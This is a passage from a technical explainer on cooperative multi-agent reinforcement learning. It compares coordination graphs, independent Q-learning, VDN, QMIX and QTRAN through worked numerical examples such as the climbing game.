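The edge-based update fits each table to a fixed share of the rewards. Even if agent 2's reward came entirely from its interaction with agent 1, half of it would go to edge 2–3. The agent-based update only requires agent 2's edges to account for its reward together, so the value can be divided between them more freely. Kok and Vlassis found that the agent-based update was more accurate in one-step problems, but the edge-based update performed slightly better in a task with several steps.

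### When only the team reward is available

Individual rewards are useful, but many environments don't provide them. For one experiment, Kok and Vlassis had to modify a benchmark because it returned only the team's total reward. Dividing the total equally among the agents is a poor substitute for individual rewards, as a small example shows.

Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the team earns 1 for each agent that chooses 1. Each agent's value function depends only on its own action. If each agent learns from half the team reward, its value is 0.75 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 0. When both choose 1, their values add up to 1.5, but the team earns 2. The estimated benefit of choosing 1 is half its true size. With ten agents, each learning from a tenth of the team reward, the estimate would be a tenth of the true benefit, and random variation in the other agents' choices would make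 it hard to detect.

Using the team error avoids this problem. The functions keep changing until their sum fits the reward, and here they can fit it exactly. The agents need only the team reward for this, but every function receives an error that includes the effects of everyone's actions. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Rewards observed | What drives the update |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated reinforcement learning, Q-learning version | Team total | Team error |
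| Sparse cooperative Q-learning, agent tables | One per agent | That agent's error |
| Sparse cooperative Q-learning, edge tables | One per agent | The edge's error, or the errors of its two agents |
| Deep coordination graphs | Team total | Team error |

### Replacing the tables with neural networks

Tables become impractical when there are many states or when agents must remember long histories. Deep coordination graphs, which Böhmer and colleagues introduced in 2020, use neural networks instead. According to the 2020 paper, Van der Pol and Oliehoek had already trained a payoff network for traffic lights in 2016 and used it on every edge. In 2019, Castellini and colleagues used a separate neural network for each local function in games with a single decision.

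The first part of a deep coordination graph is a recurrent network that turns each agent's history into a summary $z_i$ of 64 numbers. At each step it takes in the agent's latest observation, previous action and identity. All agents use the same network, so training on one agent's experience also improves the summaries for the others, while the identity input lets them behave differently.

Two small output layers then calculate the utilities and payoffs. One takes $z_i$ and gives a utility $f(a_i\mid z_i)$ for each action of agent $i$. The other takes the summaries of two agents and gives a payoff $g(a_i,a_j\mid z_i,z_j)$ for each pair of their actions. With $n$ agents and $|E|$ edges, the joint value is

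$$Q=\frac1n\sum_i f(a_i\mid z_i)+\frac{1}{2|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\big[g(a_i,a_j\mid z_i,z_j)+g(a_j,a_i\mid z_j,z_i)\big].$$

The payoff layer evaluates every pair in both orders so that the result doesn't depend on how the agents are numbered. Two agents can still have different roles, because their summaries differ.

All pairs share one payoff layer because separate layers would need too much experience. For eight agents with six actions each, separate layers would have to learn all 1,008 payoffs for every situation. With a shared layer, each pair's experience helps train the payoffs for the others. Limiting the input to the two agents' own histories also makes learning easier, although a payoff then cannot depend on anything that only a third agent has seen. In Böhmer and colleagues' experiments, versions without shared parameters learned much more slowly or ended with worse policies.

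Training uses the team reward and the standard deep Q-network method. The learner stores the last 500 episodes and trains on batches of 32. Max-plus finds the best next joint action under the current network, and an older copy of the network estimates that action's value for the learning target. The learner treats this target as fixed, so it doesn't need to differentiate through the max-plus messages.

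In coordinated reinforcement learning the gradient separates by agent, but with shared weights it combines contributions from all agents and pairs, so a central learner normally computes it. Dividing the sums by the numbers of agents and edges keeps these contributions from growing with team size, which reduces the risk of the overshoot seen with tables.

The pairwise form is still in use. *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes coordination graphs with the same utilities and pairwise payoffs, but does not divide the sums.

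### Low-rank payoffs

A payoff layer needs one output for each pair of actions. In StarCraft II combat scenarios with eight enemies, each agent has 13 actions, so the layer has $13^2=169$ outputs. Q-learning directly trains only the output for the pair of actions the agents took. The other outputs can go a long time without correction while the recurrent network beneath them keeps changing. Böhmer and colleagues warn that this can slow training and disrupt max-plus, which uses the payoffs for all actions, including rarely taken ones.

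They therefore write the payoff as a sum of $K$ products:

$$g(a_i,a_j\mid z_i,z_j)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k(a_i\mid z_i,z_j)\,v_k(a_j\mid z_i,z_j).$$

Each term needs 13 numbers for $u_k$ and 13 for $v_k$, so the layer has $26K$ outputs:

| Payoff layer | Outputs |
|---|---|
| One output per action pair | 169 |
| $K=1$ | 26 |
| $K=4$ | 104 |
| $K=6$ | 156 |
| $K=7$ | 182 |

The $26K$ outputs are fewer than the full layer's 169 only if $K$ is 6 or less. At any $K$, each action pair uses $2K$ of them, or one in 13, compared with one in 169 in the full layer. If the agents chose actions at random, each output would be trained 13 times as often as in the full layer.

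However, a low rank restricts the payoffs that $g$ can represent. With $K=1$, the values of $g$ for one action of agent $i$ are a multiple of those for any other action. Suppose two agents earn 1 whenever they choose the same one of 13 actions and 0 otherwise. Representing this exactly takes at least 12 products, even if the utilities supply part of the value. The joint value includes $g$ in both orders for each pair, giving up to $2K$ products, so $K$ must be at least 6. The agents could still act optimally with $K=1$, since only one of the 13 matches needs to receive the highest value. Böhmer and colleagues found that the full layer performed poorly in StarCraft II and used $K=1$ there.

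They also tested a version that adds a function $v(s)$ of the full state during training. This function can account for the part of the value that is the same whatever the agents do, such as the advantage of facing a weakened enemy. It adds the same amount to every joint action's value, so it doesn't affect which joint action is best, and the agents don't need to see the full state when they act.

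## What is learned when each agent has its own value function?

A per-agent value function scores each of an agent's own actions, but the meaning of the score depends on how the agent learned it. An independent learner estimates the whole team's future reward, averaged over the other agents' actions. In value-decomposition networks and QMIX, the agents' scores are combined to estimate the team's value, and an agent's score need not predict any reward by itself. The main methods range from agents that learn independently to agents whose value functions all feed into one neural network.

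### Independent Q-learning

In independent Q-learning, which Tan studied in 1993, every agent runs ordinary Q-learning on its own history and actions:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(h_i,a_i)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{b}Q_i(h_i',b)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the team reward, $h_i'$ is the agent's history after the step, and $b$ is any of the agent's own actions. The other agents don't appear in the rule, but they affect both the reward and what agent $i$ observes next. Amato explains that the agent therefore learns values averaged over the actions its teammates took during training.

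These averages change when teammates change their behavior. Suppose two agents earn 1 if they choose the same one of two actions and 0 otherwise. While agent 2 chooses action 0 in 80% of cases, agent 1's values are 0.8 for action 0 and 0.2 for action 1. If agent 2 starts choosing action 1 in 80% of cases, the correct values are reversed, although the environment is the same. Agent 2 is also adjusting to agent 1, so if they begin with different preferences and both switch, they still don't match.

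Because of this *moving-target problem*, the usual proof that Q-learning converges does not apply, since it requires a fixed environment. According to Amato, it is still unknown under what assumptions independent Q-learning converges, and to what. The problem disappears if the agents take turns learning while the others keep their policies fixed. Each learner then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the team reaches a local optimum, but the agents have to agree on whose turn it is.

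Independent learners also receive rewards they did nothing to earn. In the earlier example, ten agents choose 0 or 1 at random, and each 1 earns the team 1. An agent that chooses 1 adds exactly 1 to the reward, while the other nine add an amount that varies with a standard deviation of 1.5. The agent can still find the benefit of its action by averaging over many trials. This is harder when its teammates' behaviour is related to what it sees, because it may credit its own action for rewards that teammates earned out of view. Sunehag and colleagues call these *spurious rewards*.

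Stored experience adds to the problem because a deep Q-network normally trains on random samples of past steps, and old steps reflect how the teammates used to behave. If each agent also draws its own samples, the agents learn from different events. Amato reports that some early systems turned off stored experience for this reason, and that a later one had all agents draw the same steps.

Other remedies make the agents optimistic, on the assumption that teammates' exploration causes many bad outcomes. In 2000, Lauer and Riedmiller proposed *distributed Q-learning*, in which an agent raises its estimates but never lowers them. In the matching game, both agents then learn that either action can earn 1, so they can't choose between the actions from these estimates alone. Each agent therefore also remembers the action that last raised its estimate. Both estimates rise on the same step, so the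 remembered actions match. With full observation and no randomness in the environment, this method finds an optimal joint policy. If rewards are random, however, an agent may forever overvalue an action that once earned an unusually high reward. *Hysteretic Q-learning* is a compromise that lowers estimates more slowly than it raises them. With learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, an error of +5 raises an estimate by 0.5, and an error of −5 lowers it by 0.05.

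Despite its problems, independent Q-learning often works well enough to be a serious baseline, and it needs no contact between the agents during training.

### Sharing rewards or values with neighbours

Agents can learn to help one another if they exchange some information. Schneider, Wong and colleagues (1999), in *Distributed Value Functions*, considered networks such as power grids, where each node observes, acts and receives a reward locally but the aim is to maximise the total. With *distributed rewards*, each agent learns from a weighted sum of its own reward and its neighbours' rewards. With *distributed value functions*, it receives its neighbours' value estimates instead. Kok and Vlassis write the update as

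$$Q_i(s_i,a_i)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s_i,a_i)+\alpha\Big[R_i+\gamma\sum_{j\in\{i\}\cup\Gamma(i)}f(i,j)\max_{a_j'}Q_j(s_j',a_j')\Big],$$

where $R_i$ is agent $i$'s own reward, $\Gamma(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $f(i,j)$ is the share of agent $j$'s value that goes to agent $i$. A common choice is for every agent to divide its value equally among itself and its neighbours.

The difference between the two methods is how far a reward travels. Take three agents in a line, and suppose that agent 3 earns 1 at every step while the others earn nothing. With equal shares and a discount factor of 0.9, the values settle at:

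| What the agents share | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rewards | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Values | 2.13 | 3.91 | 3.95 | 10 |

When neighbouring agents share rewards, agent 1's value function does not include the rewards of agent 3, which is two edges away. Sharing values instead passes part of agent 3's reward to agent 1 through agent 2. Each agent therefore learns a weighted sum of the future rewards of all agents in the connected network, even though it exchanges numbers only with its neighbours.

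Each agent's function still includes no other agent's action, so the agents don't coordinate their choices within a step. The two methods also require a separate reward for each agent and a list of neighbours, so per-agent value functions do not by themselves remove the need to know which agents interact.

### Adding the values together

Value-decomposition networks (VDN) need neither individual rewards nor a list of neighbours. Each agent has a network for its own function, and the sum of these functions approximates the joint value:

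$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\approx\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i).$$

During training, a central learner adds up the agents' values for the actions they took and compares the total with a target for the whole team. The squared error is

$$L=\Big(r+\gamma\sum_i\max_{a_i'}Q_i^-(h_i',a_i')-\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)\Big)^2,$$

where $Q_i^-$ is an older copy of the network and the large brackets contain the team error. The gradient of the sum separates by agent, as in the coordinated reinforcement learning of Guestrin and colleagues, so this one error corrects every agent's network. The difference is that each function here contains only one agent's action.

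The shared error reduces the problem of spurious rewards. Suppose agent 2 is about to deliver an item worth 5, after which the episode ends. Agent 2's function already predicts 5, and agent 1, which is far away, predicts 0. The total is correct, so the error is 0 and neither function changes. An independent learner in agent 1's place would compare its prediction of 0 with the team reward of 5 and raise the value of whatever it had just done. Early in training, VDN also wrongly raises the value of agent 1's action, because agent 2's function doesn't yet account for the reward. This happens less as agent 2's function learns which of agent 2's histories lead to deliveries.

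The sum also makes the search for the best joint action trivial. Each term contains a single agent's action, so

$$\max_{\mathbf{a}}\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\sum_i\max_{a_i}Q_i(h_i,a_i).$$

Suppose agent 1's two actions score 3 and 5, and agent 2's score 4 and 1. The best total is $5+4=9$, and the agents reach it by each choosing their own higher-scoring action, without knowing the other's scores. After training, the agents can act separately, each with its own network.

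Sunehag and colleagues motivate VDN's sum of per-agent values with a team whose reward is a sum, $r_1(o_1,a_1)+r_2(o_2,a_2)$, where each term depends on one agent's observation and action. The joint value is then exactly the sum of two expected returns, $\bar Q_1(s,\mathbf{a})+\bar Q_2(s,\mathbf{a})$. But each return can still depend on both agents. For example, agent 2 may block a corridor that agent 1 needs. VDN replaces $\bar Q_1(s,\mathbf{a})$ with a function of agent 1's history and action, which is a good approximation only if that history and action contain most of the information relevant to agent 1's future rewards.

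However, training does not force $Q_1$ to equal such a return, because value can move between per-agent functions without changing the sum, as it can between payoff functions. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) therefore point out in *QMIX* that the terms are strictly utility functions, not value functions.

### Mixing the values with a neural network

Rashid and colleagues noticed that agents can choose separately even if the joint value isn't a sum. All that is required is that the best joint action consists of each agent's own best action:

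$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}}Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\;\dots,\;\arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big).$$

In 2019, Son and colleagues named this the *individual-global-max* condition. VDN satisfies it, and so does any joint value that never falls when one agent's value rises. QMIX uses this larger class. It combines the per-agent values into a joint value $Q_{\text{tot}}$ under the constraint

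$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

This is enough because, in any joint action, switching agent 1 to the action it scores highest cannot lower $Q_1$, and so cannot lower $Q_{\text{tot}}$. The same is true when agent 2 switches, and so on through the team. Once every agent has switched, the value of the joint action is at least as high as it was at the start. Since the starting joint action was arbitrary, no joint action is better than the one in which each agent takes its highest-scoring action.

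Several joint actions can tie for best. For example, the function $\max(Q_1,Q_2)$ satisfies the constraint, but if agent 1's best score is 3 and agent 2's is 1, the joint value is 3 whenever agent 1 takes its best action, whatever agent 2 does. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore states the condition in terms of sets. Every combination of individually best actions must be in the set of best joint actions, but that set may also contain others.

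QMIX combines the values in a *mixing network*. With the per-agent values in a vector $\mathbf{q}$, a mixing network with one hidden layer computes

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=\mathbf{w}(s)^\top\phi\big(W(s)\,\mathbf{q}+\mathbf{b}(s)\big)+c(s),$$

where $\phi$ is an increasing function applied to each entry. The weights in $W$ and $\mathbf{w}$ must not be negative, which guarantees the constraint. The offsets $\mathbf{b}$ and $c$ can have either sign. Separate networks called *hypernetworks* take in the state $s$ and output all these numbers, with an absolute value applied to the weights.

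For a small example, suppose each of two agents scores one action 0 and the other 1. Let $x=Q_1+Q_2$, and suppose that in the current state the mixing network computes

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=x+3\max(0,x-1).$$

The joint value is 0 if neither agent chooses its better action, 1 if one does and 5 if both do. A sum of per-agent values can't produce these numbers, because the first agent to choose well adds 1 and the second adds 4. In another state, the hypernetworks might output 0 in place of the 3, and the joint value would then be the sum of the agents' values.

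Feeding the state directly into the mixing network would be too restrictive, because the joint value could then never fall when a state input rose. The hypernetworks let the joint value depend on the state in any way. The agents don't need the state when they act, because the actions they value most together maximise the joint value under any non-negative weights. For the same reason, if an agent cannot distinguish two states and ranks its actions wrongly in one of them, no mixing network can correct the ranking. More generally, QMIX cannot exactly represent values for which an agent's best action depends on what the others choose at the same time step.

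Training works as in VDN, with $Q_{\text{tot}}$ in place of the sum. The team error passes back through the mixing network to every agent's network, so an agent whose value has a larger weight in the current state receives a larger correction. The mixing network and the hypernetworks are discarded after training.

### What the methods need to know in advance

VDN and QMIX can learn without prior knowledge of roles or interactions in the sense that nobody has to say which agents affect one another, which agent has which job, or who earned which part of the reward. Sunehag and colleagues name this as the difference from coordination graphs: their method has only the team reward and learns from experience how to divide the value. The methods compare as follows:

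| Method | Reward | List of neighbours | What connects the agents' learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | Team total | No | Nothing |
| Distributed rewards | One per agent | Yes | Neighbours' rewards |
| Distributed value functions | One per agent | Yes | Neighbours' values |
| VDN | Team total | No | One error, through a sum |
| QMIX | Team total and, in training, the state | No | One error, through a mixing network |

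VDN still makes the strong assumption that the values of the agents' actions add up. Rashid and colleagues describe it as a "degenerate fully disconnected coordination graph", meaning one with no edges between agents. The designer of a coordination graph normally chooses edges to suit the problem, but VDN uses the edgeless graph for every problem. It learns only the size of each agent's contribution.

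*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan et al., 2020) applies the same description to QMIX, but for QMIX it is true only of how the agents choose actions. The joint value in the example above, with entries 0, 1, 1 and 5, is not a sum of two per-agent functions, so a coordination graph would need an edge to represent it. The agents can still choose separately because the mixing network preserves each agent's ranking of its actions.

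Designers also build in some knowledge when they choose the observations. The designer of a coordination graph specifies which state variables each local function may use. In VDN, each function uses its agent's observations, which someone also has to choose.

The advantage over coordination graphs is also smaller than it may seem. Rashid and colleagues wrote in 2020 that specifying a suitable graph can require considerable knowledge of the problem, except when the graph is fully connected. A deep coordination graph with an edge between every pair of agents doesn't need a list of interactions either, but it makes the search harder and requires the agents to communicate.

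Some versions of VDN give each agent a *role label*, a vector that identifies the agent, such as (1, 0) for the first of two agents and (0, 1) for the second. The label lets agents that share one network behave differently, but it doesn't assign them roles in advance, so training determines what each agent does.

### How VDN performed in its first experiments

In 2017, Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on seven two-player tasks in small grid mazes. Three were maps of Fetch, in which a player earns the team 3 points for picking up an item and 5 for bringing it back. Three were maps of Switch, in which the players start at opposite ends and must pass each other to reach their goals, in some maps through narrow corridors. The last was Checkers, in which one player earns 10 points for an apple and loses 10 for a lemon, while the second gains or loses only 1. To score well as a team, the second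 player should clear the lemons and leave the apples to the first.

"Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning" compared nine architectures, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes for each architecture on each task. One was a pair of independent learners. Two were centralised. The first of these learned a value for every joint action, and the second took in both players' observations but added up a value for each player. The other six were versions of VDN with different combinations of shared weights, role labels and channels that passed information between the players' networks.

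All six versions of VDN did much better on average than the independent learners and the centralised architectures. Of the two centralised architectures, the one that added up values did better. The other can hardly have done badly because of the number of joint actions, since two players with eight actions each have only 64.

Sunehag and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the *lazy agent* problem, in which one agent learns a useful policy and the other learns to do very little because the team reward falls whenever it explores. Their example is a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals it scores. Once one player is better at scoring, a shot by the weaker player gives a worse result on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

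VDN did not fully solve this problem, since the version with separate networks also produced a lazy agent on the one-corridor Fetch map. Sharing weights prevented this, because both players then have the same policy and each can use what the other learns. But identical policies are a disadvantage when two players meet in a corridor and one has to back out. On Switch, adding role labels to the shared weights improved the results, and this combination also learned the one-corridor Fetch task perfectly. On Checkers, shared weights caused difficulties because one player's rewards are ten times as large as the other's. The information channels generally slowed learning but were very useful on Checkers.

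In a recorded game of Fetch played by agents trained with VDN, one player's value function rose shortly before that player picked up or delivered an item, while the other player's mostly did not. The network had learned to attribute most rewards to the player responsible, although it was given only the team's total reward. This is one game with two players, whose contributions are unusually easy to separate. The exact values of the two functions mean little, since only their sum has to be right.

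### What the mixing network added

Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX in 2018 on six combat scenarios in the computer game StarCraft II, with one agent per unit and 20 runs per method. Independent Q-learning did not learn to win consistently on any of them. Independent Q-learning and VDN both first learned to attack the first enemy in view, then did worse as the units tried moving around. VDN recovered by learning to combine small movements with firing, but the independent learners did not recover.

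QMIX did at least as well as VDN on every map. They performed equally well when each side had eight identical marines, a battle that a scripted rule of attacking the nearest enemy already won almost every time. The gap was largest when teams mixed unit types, and on two of these maps VDN did worse than the scripted rule. With two long-range Stalkers and three close-combat Zealots, the QMIX team used its Zealots to block the enemy Zealots while its Stalkers fired from a safe distance. The VDN team attacked without regard to position.

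QMIX differs from VDN in mixing values non-linearly and in using the state, so Rashid and colleagues also tested versions with only one of these features. On the maps with different types of unit, non-linear mixing without the state did about as well as VDN or slightly better. Versions that used the state without non-linear mixing also fell short of full QMIX. Part of QMIX's lead over VDN therefore comes from the state, which VDN never receives, and not only from non-linear mixing.

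### Where the methods stand in 2026

Most research on cooperative teams still follows the pattern of VDN and QMIX, in which agents train together and act separately. Amato calls this by far the most popular approach, but notes that methods with fully separate training sometimes do as well or better. VDN is now used mainly as a baseline, because more elaborate ways of combining the agents' values usually outperform a plain sum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents VDN as the simple case from which QMIX follows.

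QMIX remains a component of new systems. In *SACHI* (2026), for example, agents exchange information before each one computes its values, which QMIX then mixes. *Coordination Matters* (2026) still evaluates independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX alongside the policy-based method MAPPO. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) finds that VDN and QMIX suit systems that need every component to work, but not those with redundant components, where repairing one may make repairing another unnecessary.

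Several successors, such as QPLEX and ResQ, can represent joint values that QMIX cannot. Tao and colleagues show that this doesn't guarantee the team will find a good joint action. In these methods, the training loss depends on the joint action the team currently prefers. In QPLEX, a team that starts out preferring certain inferior joint actions keeps preferring them, however long it trains. In ResQ, the team can find the best joint action and later lose it. The method Tao and colleagues propose trains in rounds. Each round sets to zero the value of every joint action that is no better than the one found in the previous round, so that only improvements stand out. It did better than the earlier methods on tasks that require close coordination.

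## Which team values can each form express?

A sum of per-agent values can represent a team's value exactly only if each agent's action adds the same amount whatever the others do. QMIX lets that amount vary, as long as each agent's ranking of its actions stays the same. A coordination graph with pairwise payoffs can represent any interaction between two agents, but not every interaction among three. When a form cannot represent the true values, training produces an approximation, and the joint action that has the highest approximate value may be a poor one.

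### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier introduced the *climbing game* in 1998. Two agents make a single decision, with agent 1 choosing the row and agent 2 the column:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Action 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team does best when both agents choose action 1, but loses 30 if one chooses action 1 and the other chooses action 2.

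Suppose the agents try all nine joint actions equally often, and VDN fits a sum $f_1(a_1)+f_2(a_2)$ to the rewards by least squares. The fitted value of a cell is then its row mean plus its column mean minus the mean of the whole table. The first row and the first column both average −6.33 and the table averages −3.44, so the best cell gets $-6.33-6.33+3.44=-9.22$ instead of 11. The full fit is:

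| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | −9.2 | −10.6 | 0.8 |
| **Action 2** | −8.6 | −9.9 | 1.4 |
| **Action 3** | −1.2 | −2.6 | 8.8 |

Both agents choose action 3. The fit predicts a reward of 8.8, but the team earns 5. Agent 1 chooses action 3 only because it has the highest average reward across agent 2's actions, even though it isn't the best reply to any of them.

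This is *relative overgeneralisation*, in which agents avoid an action that is best when they coordinate because it scores badly when the others act at random. Independent Q-learners make the same mistake here because agent 1's values are the row means (−6.33, −5.67 and 1.67), which rank the actions in the same order as the fitted sum.

Some sums lead the agents to the best joint action. If each agent values action 1 at 5.5 and the others at 0, both choose action 1. But this sum also predicts 5.5 for the two cells where the team's reward is −30, so its squared error is far larger than that of the least-squares fit, and training to minimize squared error doesn't select it.

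The result also depends on how the agents explore. If agent 2 chooses action 1 more than about 61% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two actions, action 1 has the highest average payoff for agent 1 as well. If the agents instead start at (3, 3) and mostly act greedily, agent 1 can raise the payoff to 6 by switching to action 2, and agent 2 can then raise it to 7 by doing the same, which leaves them stuck at a local optimum.

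A coordination graph with one edge can represent the table exactly, because its payoff function has nine entries, one for each cell. With two agents, this payoff function is the full joint table, so the graph reduces the number of entries only for larger teams.

### What monotonic mixing adds to a sum

QMIX lies between these two forms. Rashid and colleagues illustrate what it can and cannot represent with two small games, in which each agent chooses A or B:

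| Joint action | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 2 |
| A, B or B, A | 1 | 1 |
| B, B | 8 | 8 |

The first game has the same form as the earlier example with values 0, 1, 1 and 5, so QMIX can represent it exactly but a sum cannot. The best-fitting sum gives −1.5, 2.5 and 6.5. It still ranks (B, B) first, so a VDN team would play this game correctly.

The wrong value can lead to a wrong choice one step earlier. Rashid and colleagues let agent 1 first choose between this game and a safe one that always gives a reward of 7. After 5,000 episodes of random play, VDN estimated the value of (B, B) at 6.51 and therefore chose the safe game, while QMIX estimated it at 8.00 and correctly chose the other game. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses the example to show how a plain sum undervalues coordination. In randomly generated games with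 two to four agents, QMIX's estimate of the highest reward was also much more accurate than VDN's.

In the second game, each agent's best action is to copy the other, so neither has a fixed ranking of its actions. QMIX cannot represent this. Under uniform play, its best fit gives (B, B) its true value of 8 and gives each of the other three joint actions 1.33, the average of their true values (2, 1 and 1). The team still correctly chooses (B, B), because only the values of the other three are wrong, and they remain lower.

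The climbing game is less forgiving. The least-squares fit under the monotonic constraint, again with all nine joint actions sampled equally, is:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 4.25 | −17.67 | 4.25 |
| **Action 2** | −17.67 | −17.67 | 4.25 |
| **Action 3** | 4.25 | 0 | 5 |

The total squared error is 997, down from 1,576 for the sum, and the estimated value of the best cell rises from −9.2 to 4.25. The agents still choose action 3 and receive a reward of 5.

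Such failures can occur without large penalties. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* analyses a game in which two agents each decide whether to repair a component. Suppose the system needs only one working component, and the team earns 0 if neither agent repairs, 8 if one does and 6 if both do. The best-fitting sum of per-agent values assigns 8.5 to two repairs and 5.5 to one. QMIX's best fit assigns 7.33 whether one or both agents repair, but each agent still ranks repairing above doing nothing. With either method, both agents repair and the team earns 6 instead of 8.

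*ConcaveQ* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) makes a much broader claim against monotonic mixing. It proves an upper bound on the share of states in which monotonic mixing can recover the best joint action, and this bound shrinks towards zero as the team grows. The proof assumes that the best joint actions are spread at random over the states and that each agent sees only its own part of the state. Under those assumptions, agents that act separately would rarely choose the best joint action whatever function mixed their values, so the bound mostly reflects the agents' missing information.

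### When pairs are not enough

Pairwise graphs cannot express every team value either, even with three agents who have two actions each. Suppose the team earns a reward of 1 if an even number of agents choose action 1, and 0 otherwise. Whatever any two agents choose, one of the third agent's actions earns 1 and the other earns 0, so the reward averages 1/2 if the third agent picks uniformly at random.

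When the agents act uniformly at random, the actions of any two give no information about the reward, so the best pairwise fit is the constant 1/2. Adding edges cannot help, since the graph already contains all three. Because the fit gives every joint action the same value, the team can only choose at random, and it succeeds half the time. A single function of all three actions represents the game exactly with eight entries.

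QMIX and pairwise coordination graphs can each represent some rewards that the other cannot. If a team of three agents receives a reward of 1 only when all three choose action 1, QMIX can represent the reward because choosing action 1 never lowers it. A pairwise graph cannot, because the reward depends on all three actions together. However, a pairwise graph can represent a reward of 1 for two agents choosing the same action, which QMIX cannot.

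### Six one-shot games

In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues compared such forms on games with six agents and a single decision. Each local function covered one, two or three agents and had its own small neural network. For groups of two and three, they tried every possible group, six random overlapping groups, and random groups that didn't overlap. They also tested a network with a separate output for every joint action. They trained each model on 100,000 joint actions sampled uniformly at random and repeated every experiment ten times.

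The table shows how much reward the team lost by choosing the joint action with the highest learned value, after the networks were trained together to make their outputs sum to the team reward. The highest possible reward is 3 in the dispersion game and 6 in the others.

| Game | Single agents | All pairs | All groups of three | All joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
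| Aloha | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Penalty | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Platonia dilemma | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the dispersion game, the agents must split evenly between two actions. Neither action is better in itself, so there is nothing for single-agent functions to represent, but pairwise functions can represent a preference for choosing different actions. In Aloha, neighbouring islands interfere if they broadcast at the same time. With single-agent functions, every island stayed silent, whereas functions over all pairs produced the best broadcasting pattern. In a sixth game, firefighters can each reach two houses. Single-agent functions gave 700 of the 779 optimal choices, and functions over all pairs gave all 779.

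The climb game is a six-agent relative of the climbing game. The team earns 6 if all six agents choose action 0, nothing if only some do, and 3 if nobody does. Only the model with all pairs found the best joint action. Larger groups can represent everything that pairs can, so it seems odd that groups of three failed. The exact least-squares fits explain it:

| Local functions | Value if nobody chooses action 0 | Value if all six do |
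|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3 | 6 |
| Single agents | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| All pairs | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| All groups of three | 2.6 | −0.7 |

With pairs, the fitted value is a quadratic function of the number of agents that choose action 0. It starts high, dips in the middle where the reward is 0, and must then rise again, which favours the best joint action. Pairs succeeded partly by luck, because groups of three allow a cubic, which fits the other 728 joint actions better but turns down at the end. In the penalty game, where agents must all choose the same one of two good actions and are penalised for mixing them, pairs did worse than single agents.

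Every factorisation failed on the Platonia dilemma, in which a team of six agents earns 6 if exactly one sends a telegram and nothing otherwise. The team earns more on average when a given agent stays idle, because another agent may send. The least-squares fit with all pairs predicts a reward of 3.0 when one agent sends but 5.6 when nobody does, so all six stay idle and earn nothing. Groups of three produce the same fit. Only the network with an output for every joint action solved the game. The same kind of network usually missed the optimum in the climb game, where it had only about 137 examples for each of 729 joint actions.

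Castellini and colleagues sampled uniformly to test how well each form represents the whole value function. A learner that increasingly repeats its best joint actions weights the errors differently, so it might not fail on the same games. Still, their results show that adding larger groups can make the team's choice worse while improving the overall fit.

### Corrections to monotonic mixing

To act well, a team needs only the right best joint action, and per-agent values can always express that if the agents see the full state. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, build on this. They train an unrestricted network for the joint value $Q$ and, alongside it, per-agent values that need not add up to it. Writing $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ for the joint action in which each agent takes its highest-scoring action, they require

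$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)+V(\mathbf{h})\ \ge\ Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\quad\text{for every }\mathbf{a},$$

with equality at $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$. The term $V$ doesn't depend on the actions. These conditions guarantee that $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is optimal: the left side is largest at $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$, where it equals $Q(\mathbf{h},\bar{\mathbf{a}})$, so no joint action can have a higher value.

In the climbing game, both agents can value their three actions at 5.5, 3.5 and 2.5, with $V=0$. The agents' values sum to 11 for the best cell, which matches its reward exactly, and to 7, 6 and 5 for the other three cells with positive rewards. The sum is 9 for the two cells worth −30, but QTRAN doesn't penalise overestimates of joint actions the team won't choose.

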